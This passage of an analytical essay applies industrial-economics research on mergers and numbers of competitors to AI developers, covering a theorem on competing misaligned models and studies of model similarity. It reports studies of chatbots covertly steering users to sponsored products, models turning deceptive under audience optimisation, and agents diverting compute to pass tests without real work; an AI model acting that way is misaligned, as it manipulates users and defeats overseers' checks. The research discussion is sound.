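The last step estimates what firms thought each choice would cost, using a monthly record of what they did. A firm could merge with a rival, invest to lower its costs, close down or carry on as before, and an outsider could enter. The earlier steps show what each choice would have earned, so its cost can be inferred from how often firms chose it. If firms rarely invest when investment looks profitable, for example, the estimated cost of investing is high.

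In the model, at most one firm, chosen at random, can act each month. It picks the most valuable option, taking into account everything its rivals might do later. An investment raises the firm's productivity by one step. A merger gives the combined firm the higher of the two firms' productivity levels, plus a random gain that averages one step. The economists assume that demand disappears at the end of 2025, which lets them solve the model backwards from that date.

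The data are thin for such a complex model. They cover 1,766 firm-months but only six mergers, about 25 investments, about five closures and one entry, and the investments are inferred from changes in estimated costs. The results therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Some checks came out fairly well. The predicted profit margins track Western Digital's accounts closely and Seagate's loosely, and at least three of the six purchase prices were close to the model's valuation of the firm sold.

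Igami and Uetake's main finding about innovation is that a firm's readiness to invest rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three and levels off beyond three or four. A monopolist has less to gain from success than a firm racing one or two rivals. With more firms, readiness to invest keeps rising gently for the most productive firms and in the industry's early years, when success would bring profits for a long time. It often falls among weak firms and late in the industry's life, because extra competition leads firms to give up.

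The plateau describes each firm's readiness to invest, not the industry's total. If ten firms are each as ready to invest as five would be, the industry makes about twice as many investments. Where the curve is flat, a sixth or seventh firm still adds investments of its own, without changing how readily the others invest.

### Where to stop mergers

Igami and Uetake could use the fitted model to simulate the industry's history under different merger rules. A rule with a threshold of three blocks any merger once three or fewer firms remain. American regulators acted roughly in line with this rule between 1996 and 2011. They blocked none of the high-tech mergers that would have reduced a market from five significant competitors to four, a third of those from four to three, and all of those from three to two or from two to one.

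The table compares other thresholds with that one. The welfare figures come from the 2016 draft, which averages 10,000 simulated histories for each rule and gives later years less weight. The other columns come from the 2019 slides, which use a revised model.

| Threshold for blocking mergers | Change in consumers' benefit | Change in total welfare | Innovations | Mergers | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
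| 1 (all mergers allowed) | −24.12% | −14.64% | 45.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −7.40% | −4.74% | 47.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 48.8 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 4 | +0.45% | +0.21% | 49.4 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | +0.65% | +0.26% | 49.9 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | +0.73% | +0.24% | 50.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 |

Firms anticipate stricter merger rules, which reduces the rules' benefit. Part of the value of a struggling drive maker is the chance that a rival will buy it. When regulators remove that chance, fewer firms enter, more close, and those that remain have less reason to invest. In the simulations, raising the threshold from three to six prevents about 1.5 mergers but causes about 1.4 more closures. Under the best policy in the 2016 draft, regulators falsely promise to allow every merger, wait for the promise to attract investment, and then block mergers once three firms are left. Igami and Uetake point out that a government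 can do this only once.

The recommended threshold changed as the work progressed. In their draft of July 2015, Igami and Uetake suggested that a stricter policy could reduce welfare. By December they favoured a threshold of about four, and in July 2016, five. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 version that put it at six. In the 2019 slides, thresholds of four to six do slightly better than three, and the published paper concludes that the customary three is approximately right.

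This is less of a reversal than it looks. In the 2016 draft, raising the threshold from three to five improves welfare by only about a quarter of one percent, so five could already be called the best threshold and three good enough. When the difference is that small, small changes in the assumptions can change which threshold is best. Even in the 2016 draft, the best threshold goes from five to six if distant years count as much as near ones. Between 2016 and 2019, Igami and Uetake also revised their estimate of how strongly customers respond to price and changed how merging firms bargain in the main version of the model. The welfare differences are too small to establish either three or five as the right number of firms.

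The evidence of harm from going below three firms is much stronger. The harm appears in the 2016 draft, the slides and the simulations of a faster-declining industry, and it is many times larger than any gain from going above three. But it comes mainly from high prices. Allowing every merger reduces consumers' benefit by almost a quarter but the number of innovations by only about 7 percent. Innovation falls so little partly because the mergers take years to happen, so even this rule leaves an average of 5.8 firms over the whole period. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how an industry would innovate under a long monopoly.

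### The mergers of 2011 and 2012

Bennato and colleagues studied what happened after the last round of mergers, which took the industry from five makers to three. To get approval in Europe and the United States, Western Digital had to sell Hitachi's production lines for 3.5-inch drives. Toshiba, the third surviving firm, bought them and so also gained from the consolidation.

They used four measures of innovation. Research spending as a share of revenue and an index of patent activity measured inputs. For outputs, they used the number of new drives on sale and the price per gigabyte, based on data on 1,931 drives that Amazon sold between 2001 and 2016. After the mergers, research spending as a share of revenue rose and the price per gigabyte fell at all three firms. Seagate and Toshiba introduced new drives at a faster rate than before, and Western Digital at a slower one.

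Those changes might have happened without the mergers, so Bennato and colleagues compared the disk makers with makers of flash storage, which keeps data on chips. By this comparison, research intensity still rose at all three disk makers. Seagate also got more out of its research, in both new drives and lower prices. The evidence for Western Digital was mixed, and some estimates changed sign depending on the assumed delay between the mergers and their effects. The estimates for Toshiba were implausibly large, perhaps because storage accounts for only about a quarter of the company's research spending and Toshiba does not report that portion separately.

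No method could fully remove the comparison's weaknesses. Every disk maker took part in a merger, so none could serve as a control, and flash makers compete with disk makers to some extent. Western Digital's research intensity had also started to rise in 2009, before its merger. The study is good evidence that research did not collapse when five firms became three, but weaker evidence that the mergers caused the increase.

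Patents were a poor guide to innovation. Bennato and colleagues found that research spending predicted new products better than patent activity did. *Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2026), by Igami and three co-authors, found that patent counts and citations failed to predict new products and manufacturing processes among flat-screen makers.

China's competition authority added conditions requiring both buyers to run the acquired research operations separately for a time and setting a minimum for their research spending. Western Digital had to keep Hitachi's business separate for two years, and ended up with about 81,000 employees to Seagate's 54,000 while shipping a similar amount of storage. In 2012 the industry therefore had three owners but more than three separately run research organisations. Bennato and colleagues regard the duplication as inefficient. It was inefficient for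 making disks, but a second team with its own judgment could be worth paying for when the aim is to try out different model values.

Neither this study nor Igami and Uetake's counts the distinct research paths the firms followed, so neither directly tests the theories of R&D diversity. The number of new drives comes closest, but it is a loose measure of variety because, on average, a manufacturer released another drive of exactly the same capacity every six months.

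### Thresholds for price competition

Economists have looked for a critical number of firms in other markets too, mostly to learn when prices become competitive. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, studied five trades, including doctors, dentists and plumbers, in 202 isolated American towns. They lacked data on profits, so they asked how many residents a town needs to support one firm, two firms, and so on.

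Suppose a lone dentist needs 2,000 residents to stay in business. If a second dentist arrived and neither cut fees, a town of 4,000 would support both. If competition lowers their fees, each needs more patients, so the town must have more than 4,000 residents to support both. A rise in the number of residents needed per firm is therefore a sign of tougher competition. Bresnahan and Reiss found that almost all the change in competition came with the second and third firms. Once a market had between three and five firms, another entrant made little difference.

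Three firms may still be worse than twenty, because the method detects when competition stops getting tougher, which can happen before it is as tough as it could be. In the one trade for which Bresnahan and Reiss had prices, prices fell when the second and third sellers arrived and then levelled off, but stayed higher than in a competitive city market.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten had reached a similar number from theory alone in 1973. *A simple model of imperfect competition* gives identical firms the chance to agree to limit their output. When there are few firms, each does best by joining the agreement. As their number grows, staying outside and profiting from the others' restraint becomes more tempting. Four firms collude in his model and six usually do not, so the dividing line is five.

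Laboratory markets become competitive with fewer firms than Selten's model predicts. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had volunteers play the managers of two, three, four or five competing firms, each choosing how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded, holding back output to keep the price up. Groups of three mostly produced what theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. Fewer firms may have been enough for competition because the volunteers, unlike the firms in Selten's model, could not make binding agreements.

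These results are reasonably consistent, and they suggest that five frontier developers are probably enough to keep prices in check, so long as customers can switch and the developers do not make agreements with each other. But the results concern how many rivals a market needs to make it unprofitable for sellers to hold back from competing. That takes only a few, and the number has no obvious connection with how many sets of model values are worth trying.

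### What counts as better

Disk makers knew what to aim for, because everybody wanted more capacity at a lower cost. Peter Knight, a former executive at Seagate and Conner, described drives to Igami and Uetake as a "completely undifferentiated product". Computer makers bought the cheapest drive of reasonable quality, whoever made it. A firm that improved capacity and cost could therefore tell from its sales that it had succeeded, and its rivals knew what they had to match.

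Even within this agreed aim, the 2016 draft studies a narrow kind of progress. Its model takes as given that the amount of data that fits on a disk doubled about every twelve months, and innovation means a firm's efforts to lower its own costs relative to that trend. (The 2019 version adds separate investments in frontier technology.) The plateau thus describes how eagerly firms pursue a goal they already share. With model values, part of the task is to find out which goal to pursue. Users differ over how blunt a chatbot should be, and there is no measure like price per gigabyte to settle which degree of bluntness is best.

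Prices can also be competitive when products barely differ. Firms undercut each other most when their products are alike, because customers then have no reason to pay more for one than for another. Five developers selling nearly identical models at low prices could look highly competitive by Bresnahan and Reiss's method while testing only one set of values. Two developers with very different models might charge more but reveal more about what users want.

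Counting the firms in an industry can also miss new approaches that come from outside it. The main alternative to the spinning disk was flash storage, and many of its leading makers, such as Micron, SK Hynix and Intel, were chip companies rather than disk makers. Igami and Uetake left purely flash-based drives out of their model, partly because including them would have meant modelling the chip industry too. Someone who counted only disk makers would have seen competitors fall to three just as customers were gaining a real choice between technologies.

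Whether the firms are old or new also matters. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Igami studied drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and found that established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt new kinds of drive, even though innovation cost them less. At least 57 percent of the gap arose because a new drive took sales from the drives they already sold. A developer with a popular chatbot has a similar reason not to change the chatbot's manner, because a change could upset loyal users, whom a newcomer doesn't yet have.

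## A theorem on how competing misaligned models can serve a user

Disk makers and their customers agreed on what made a drive better, but AI developers may want things that their users do not, such as more purchases, longer conversations or a particular vote. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proves that competition can still give a user nearly as much as a perfectly trustworthy model would. The developers can all be misaligned with the user, as long as they are misaligned in sufficiently different ways.

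The theorem is about incentives, not discovery. It assumes that developers already know what would serve the user best, so the only question is whether they will offer it. In Hayek's procedure, nobody knows this beforehand. But the theorem does specify exactly how developers' aims must differ for competition to serve the user, and from that we can work out how many developers are needed.

### Utility functions and the convex hull

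A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here an outcome consists of the user's action and a state of the world that the user cannot observe directly. If the user is a doctor, the action might be prescribing a drug and the state might be the patient's illness. The user has one utility function, u, and each developer has its own, U₁ to Uₙ. Developers care about what the user does even when the user follows a rival's advice, just as a drug company profits from a prescription whichever chatbot suggested it.

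The *convex hull* of several functions is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The convex hull of three towns on a map is the triangle with the towns at its corners. A village inside the triangle may be far from all three towns, but its position is still a weighted average of theirs.

Collina and colleagues assume that the user's utility function lies in or near the convex hull of the developers' functions. That is, there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every action a and state y,

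|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₙUₙ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The constant shifts every outcome equally, so it changes nobody's choices. The error, ε (epsilon), is the largest gap between the mix and the user's true utility. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 means that the mix is never off by more than a twentieth of the scale. The weights only have to exist, so nobody needs to know them, and no user has to blend several models' answers.

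### The game and the proof

Several games appear in the paper. The one closest to the consumer market has four steps:

1. Each developer releases a model and cannot change it afterwards.
2. The user works out how useful each model would be on average and picks the best one.
3. The user talks to that model, learns what it reveals, and acts.
4. The user and all the developers, including those the user passed over, receive their utilities from the result.

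The theorem describes the game's Nash equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own model. Let V be the average utility the user would get from a perfectly aligned model, one whose developer had exactly the user's utility function. In every equilibrium, the user gets at least V − 2ε.

The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose that the user gets only E in some equilibrium, and E is less than V − 2ε.
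2. Any developer could replace its model with the perfectly aligned one. The user would then pick that model, because V is greater than E, and the outcome would be the same whichever developer had made the change.
3. In an equilibrium no developer gains by doing this, so each developer's utility with the aligned model is at most what it gets now.
4. The same must hold for the weighted average of the developers' utilities. This step needs the weights to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.
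5. The weighted average is always within ε of u − c. With the aligned model, it is therefore at least V − c − ε, and at present it is at most E − c + ε.
6. So V − c − ε ≤ E − c + ε, which means that E is at least V − 2ε. This contradicts the first step.

Informally, the developers' combined interest is almost the user's interest, so if the user does badly, at least one developer would gain by offering something better.

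In two further theorems, the user can consult every model before acting. One gives the same 2ε bound if a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action. The other allows for a user who usually, but not always, picks the better action, but its bound is of little practical use. With ten possible actions and a 5 percent chance of failure, reducing one of the error terms to 0.1 would take about 600 trillion rounds of conversation.

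The developers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The two lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge will convict without further information. The defence lawyer always identifies the innocent but also passes off half of the guilty as innocent, the largest share for which the judge will still acquit. The judge gets an average utility of 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The lawyers' opposed interests do not help the judge, because neither lawyer responds to the other.

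### Three sponsored medical models

The paper's main illustration is a doctor who consults medical models, each with a drug company as its sponsor. Collina and colleagues describe it only in words, but it is easy to put numbers to. Suppose there are three drugs, each the right one for a third of patients. The models can tell from test results which drug a patient needs, and the doctor cannot. On a scale of 100, the right drug is worth 60 to the doctor and a wrong one 48. Each sponsor shares the doctor's concern for the patient but gains another 30 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who needs drug A, the utilities are:

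| Prescription | Doctor | Sponsor of A | Sponsor of B | Sponsor of C | Sponsors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 48 | 48 | 78 | 48 | 58 |
| C | 48 | 48 | 48 | 78 | 58 |

No sponsor is well aligned with the doctor. The sponsor of B would rather see this patient on the wrong drug, which gives it a utility of 78 instead of 60. But the sponsors' average utility is always 10 more than the doctor's, because every prescription pleases one sponsor and disappoints two. Equal weights and a constant of −10 therefore reproduce the doctor's utility exactly.

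Suppose the doctor relies on B's model, which correctly identifies the patients who need A but recommends B for everyone else. The doctor gets two-thirds of prescriptions right and averages 56, while the sponsors of A, B and C average 66, 76 and 56. If the sponsor of C releases an honest model, the doctor switches to it and averages 60, and each sponsor averages 70. The sponsor of C gains 14 by doing this, so the slanted arrangement is not an equilibrium. Nor is any other slanted arrangement, because whenever the doctor averages less than 60, the average across the three sponsors is below 70. At least one sponsor then gets less than 70 and would do better by releasing an honest model.

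If the maker of C has no model, an equal mix of the other two sponsors' utilities is wrong by up to 7.5 points. The theorem then guarantees the doctor only 45, less than the 52 from giving every patient the same drug. The doctor still does well in this example because both remaining sponsors want the patients who need C, and each can win the doctor over by being slightly more honest than the other, until both are completely honest. The convex hull condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the user to do well.

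A bias that all the developers share is much more dangerous. Suppose instead that there is one drug, that a third of patients need no drug, and that every sponsor gains 30 whenever the doctor prescribes it. If the models reveal nothing, the doctor prescribes the drug to everyone and averages 56, while each sponsor averages 86. An honest model would raise the doctor's average to 60 but lower each sponsor's to 80, so no sponsor has a reason to release an honest model, however many sponsors there are.

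The condition also implies that, for one user, a suitable merger would work as well as competition, although Collina and colleagues do not discuss this implication. A company that owned all three drugs in the first example would not care which one the doctor prescribed, so its model would be honest. More generally, a company holding the developers' interests in the proportions w₁ to wₙ would want almost exactly what the user wants. Separate developers become important when users differ, because each user then needs different proportions and a merged company has only one set.

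### Developers and dimensions of value

The condition limits how many kinds of user a given number of developers can cover. The following is an inference from the theorem, not a result in the paper.

Any utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each combination of action and state. Mixing n such lists produces only lists in their span, which has at most n dimensions. So n developers can cover at most n independent directions of value, not counting the constant.

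Suppose that all users want accurate answers and differ only in how much they prefer candour to comfort. A single developer can match only one mixture of accuracy and candour. Two developers can together cover every user if one puts more weight on candour than any user does and the other puts less weight on it than any user does. If users also differ over freedom and caution, covering them takes at least three developers. In general, users who share one aim and differ in d independent ways need at least d + 1 developers. Five developers could therefore cover at most four such differences, and eleven could cover at most ten.

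Even that minimum requires some developers to have more extreme aims than any user has. Suppose users are spread evenly over a square, with candour along one side and freedom along the other. Three developers form a triangle, and a triangle that contains the whole square must have corners outside it. If no developer is more extreme than the users, it takes four, one at each corner. With ten differences instead of two, it takes 11 developers if some can be more extreme than the users, and 1,024 if none can.

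These numbers are needed to guarantee every user a perfect result, but users can do well without that guarantee, as the example with two sponsors showed. Developers can also leave out differences that matter little, which makes ε slightly larger. The practical question is then how many large, independent differences there are among users.

The evidence on this is thin and inconsistent. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each person's taste in chatbot answers as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, which is nearly the same mathematical form as the convex hull condition. On PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, using more than six functions brought diminishing returns. Meeting the condition with six functions would take at least six developers. But the test used only 40 ratings per person, and more functions might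 have helped if there had been more data.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no usable individual differences in the same collection or in a second one, Community Alignment. Their method splits each person's taste into a shared part and a personal part. In Community Alignment, deleting all the personal parts changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method can find strong personal tastes, since accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent when the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data.

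The preferences people share predicted only about 67 percent of choices in Community Alignment, and Eldagla and colleagues caution that they may have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. This weakens the reading that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, in which case a few developers would be plenty. Eldagla and colleagues' tests with artificial users also confirm the smallest case of the counting argument. When some users liked exactly what others disliked, one scoring function with non-negative weights predicted choices no better than chance, while two predicted 89 percent of choices.

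Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the user and miss at random. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough models will be close to the user's utility. Their formula for a sufficient number of models is

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / 2ε²

where δ (delta) is the chance of failure. With ten actions, a hundred states, a 5 percent chance of failure and an ε of 0.1, this comes to 530 models. For five models, the formula gives an ε slightly above 1, which is the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. The formula is cautious, and well-chosen weights can do better than a simple average. Still, an industry of five to eleven developers cannot count on random errors to cancel, and errors that the developers share will not cancel at any number.

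### Experiments on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted mix of models can match a user better than any one model does. For ethical judgments, they had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person who relies on gut feeling, and used those scores to stand in for the user. They then had another model rephrase the instructions in 100 ways, and treated GPT-4.1 mini with each rephrasing as a separate imperfect model. For films, the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset stood in for the user, and the 100 models came from rephrased instructions to rate films like an average viewer. They fitted the weights on part of each dataset and measured the error on the rest.

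| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Error reduction, weights adding up to one | about 52% | about 71% |
| Error reduction, any non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
| Models with weight above zero, out of 100 (any non-negative weights) | about 18 | about 26 |

The reductions are in average squared error relative to the best single model, so the typical error fell by less, roughly 30 percent for ETHICS and 50 percent for MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single model. The gain therefore came from finding the right weights, and the market in the theorem does not need to find them.

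The main weakness is that all 100 models were one model with different instructions. In the ETHICS test the same model also played the user, and it is not surprising that judgments from rephrased prompts surround those from the original prompt. A second round got similar results with prompts for more distinct characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres. These results show that prompts can produce useful variety in a model's judgments, but they are little evidence about competition between developers, because a hundred versions of one company's model would all still serve that company's interests.

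Collina and colleagues also compared the answers of nine separate language models with those of 50 randomly chosen Americans on each of four sets of opinion poll questions. The best mix of the models' answers with non-negative weights consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is better evidence, although a model's answers to a poll may not reflect what its developer wants users to do. Whether real developers' models differ enough needs to be measured directly. All these tests also measure average error, whereas the theorem depends on the worst case.

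The researchers also simulated the game itself, in markets of up to five or six developers. Each developer started with the advice it would give without rivals. The developers then took turns, each changing its advice if doing so would win over the user and benefit itself. The user usually did better than the theorem guarantees, in a few cases exactly as well, and never worse. In most of the markets, adding a second developer significantly improved the user's outcome. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the convex hull condition failed.

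These markets had only a handful of states and actions, and the user had no information to contribute. The large gain from a second developer fits the example of the two drug sponsors, where rivalry alone was enough. It also resembles Bresnahan and Reiss's finding that the second and third firms do most to make a market competitive.

### Many users at once

The original theorem covers a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. The result depends on whether developers can give each user a different model, for example with a chatbot that remembers past conversations, or must give everyone the same one.

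When models are personalised, the guarantee still holds for every user if two conditions are met. Each developer's interests must divide into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a non-negative mix of the developers' parts for that user. The proof is much the same as before. If one user is doing badly, some developer can profit by improving the model for that user alone.

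If each developer must offer every user the same model, the market can fail completely. Suppose there are two developers and two users with identical needs. The first developer gains 1 if the first user learns the truth and 2 if the second user stays ignorant. The second developer has the same payoffs with the users swapped. A model that informs one user informs both, so a developer that released an honest one would give up 2 to gain 1. Both developers keep silent, and neither user learns anything. If the developers could tailor their models to each user, each would inform the user it wanted informed, and both users would learn the truth.

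The result holds for the common model under a stricter condition. Each developer's utility must be close to a non-negative mix of the users' utilities, so that no developer wants any user to do badly, and the developers must be able to reveal everything they know. Even then, one new user with unusual preferences can make the result fail for the others, which doesn't happen with personalised models.

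A developer that personalises can have a different interest in each user, rather than one fixed set of aims for everyone, so the number of developers need not grow with the number of ways users differ. Personalisation could thus partly make up for a small number of firms, if developers use it to serve users and not to exploit what they know about them.

Collina and colleagues tested these conditions by treating demographic groups in opinion polls as users and language models as developers. Their measure of coverage is higher when the guarantee for the worst-served group is weaker. For groups divided by political ideology, it ranged from about 7 with the best single model to over 10,000 with the worst, and adding one or two models reduced it greatly. The measure stabilized with two or three models for most ways of dividing the population, but took four or five for religion, which has more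 groups. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to match, and matching Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models.

The present industry could reach these numbers, but they apply to broad groups. When the researchers divided people more finely, from two groups up to five, coverage of the worst-served group got worse faster than the average fit improved. We would expect this from the counting argument if developers offer everyone the same model.

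The extension also allows developers to know different amounts, but its guarantee covers only what the developers who satisfy the condition all know. A developer half a year behind the frontier might supply a missing direction of value, but a guarantee that relies on that developer would cover only what its weaker model can also work out.

### Users who misjudge the models

The theorem depends most on the assumption that users judge models correctly. The user calculates how useful each model will be and draws the right conclusions from what the model reveals. A slanted model loses the user because the user can tell that it is slanted.

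*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested something close to this with 2,012 people who chose an e-book to keep from a selection in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3 percent of that chatbot group reported noticing any bias. Adding labels and an explicit warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7 percent, but even fewer people noticed the bias.

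The effect was similar for all five models in the study, each from a different developer. A user who switched models would have met much the same persuasion, as with the sponsors who shared a bias. But each person in the study used only one chatbot, once. People who compare several chatbots over months may learn more, especially about purchases they can judge afterwards.

Users can also defend themselves if they know how. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request added by the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful. But users must first suspect a slant, and most of the book buyers did not.

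The theorem also assumes that developers want to influence what users do. A developer that mainly wants subscribers does not fit this assumption, because its profit depends on whether users choose it. If users judged models correctly, such developers would compete to be the most useful, and two developers might be enough. But competition rewards flattery if users respond to how a model makes them feel.

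*Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) finds this kind of failure in simulations where language models learn to win over an audience. Its abstract reports that a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The results do not contradict the theorem, because an audience that rewards deception is not judging its own interests correctly. But they suggest that adding competitors could make matters worse where users judge badly.

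Another strong assumption is that users and developers play an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that real users and developers may not find them. Their proof also requires developers to commit to fixed models. This is reasonable for a model whose parameters stay the same after release, but less so for an AI agent that remembers and adapts, or for a developer that changes its model every few weeks.

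Finally, the theorem protects only the user. If a model helps its user at a stranger's expense, the condition doesn't include the stranger's loss. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, approaches this problem through prices. In Pinter's model, firms assign computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. Diversion makes the remaining useful work more profitable, and since the agents care partly about profit, this discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and no single investor takes responsibility for that risk. When a single controller directs the agents of many firms in the same model, putting more firms under its control can increase or reduce diversion, because the controller gains from the lower wages that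 diversion causes but also bears more of the shared losses.

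## How alike the models of different developers are

If developers' models keep turning out alike, ten firms may discover little more than two would. The convex hull condition concerns the directions in which developers' aims differ, but the search for good values also depends on how much their trial results differ. Simple statistics show that the benefit of having more developers shrinks quickly as their models become more alike.

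### A model of correlated search

Suppose each developer tries one set of model values without knowing how well it will serve people, and each result is a draw from the same bell curve. Part of the result is common to all developers, perhaps because they learned from the same data or misjudged users in the same way, and the rest is specific to each developer. The correlation between any two results, ρ, is the common part's share of the variance. The trials are independent if ρ is 0 and all give the same result if ρ is 1.

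The common part raises or lowers every result together, so it cannot put one developer ahead of another. Only the individual part can, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole result. The expected gain of the best trial over the average one is therefore

gain = √(1 − ρ) × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of a single result.

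| Developers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Five developers with a correlation of 0.75 do about as well as two independent ones. At that correlation, it would take about 60 developers to match five independent ones. Lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5 would help five developers slightly more than adding seven more at 0.75. If each developer runs several trials, n is the number of trials rather than firms, but trials within one firm are probably more alike than trials in different firms.

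Nobody has measured ρ for model values. To measure it, a researcher would have to score how well each developer's choices serve people on many questions, then check whether developers succeed and fail on the same ones. Existing studies measure how similar the models' answers are, which is easier. Two models can word their answers differently and still make the same mistake about what users need, so a similarity score of 0.8 does not mean ρ is 0.8.

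The calculation covers a single round of trials. Over a longer period, variety also protects ideas that look wrong at first. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess stomach acid. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria, and by 1984 they had evidence that proved them right. The paper uses such cases to argue for diverse teams of AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to developers, because if they all drop an unpopular approach at once, none of them will find out if it was better.

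### Metaphors for time

Most research on how alike models are compares their wording and ideas rather than their values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times. The study compared the answers by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with close meanings have a similarity near 1.

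"Artificial Hivemind" reported strong similarity between the answers that different developers' models give to the same question. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared several phrases. In the study's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 metaphors formed two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

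*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalysed the answers of 43 of the original ones. Two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the new data, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of it. Three clustering methods that used more dimensions all found more than two groups, and one found more than 40 groups in the original answers.

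But the groups differ greatly in size. When the researchers had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, 80.5 percent of the new answers mentioned a river, as did 90.2 percent of the original ones, only 3.3 percent of which mentioned weaving. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but one dominant idea with many rare alternatives is hardly more varied in practice. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

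Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. They compared their scores with pairs of answers to different questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

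It is unclear how much of this similarity is peculiar to AI. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study had a usable sample of human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 percent for tools. When the request was simply for a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

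The census also compared models with people, using a survey that recorded the first examples Americans thought of in 20 of the same categories. The most common answer accounted for an average of 69 percent of answers among models and 36 percent among people, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For the 14 categories with full data on people, Parikh gave each model one vote and calculated the effective number of answers, which, like the effective number of firms, gives less weight to small shares. The effective number was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one.

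Even models that avoided the usual answer tended to agree on the alternative. When a model did not name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91 percent of the time. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers, and the averages for American frontier developers and Chinese laboratories were almost the same. The most unusual answers came from lightly trained models and from models that small developers had trained to have a persona.

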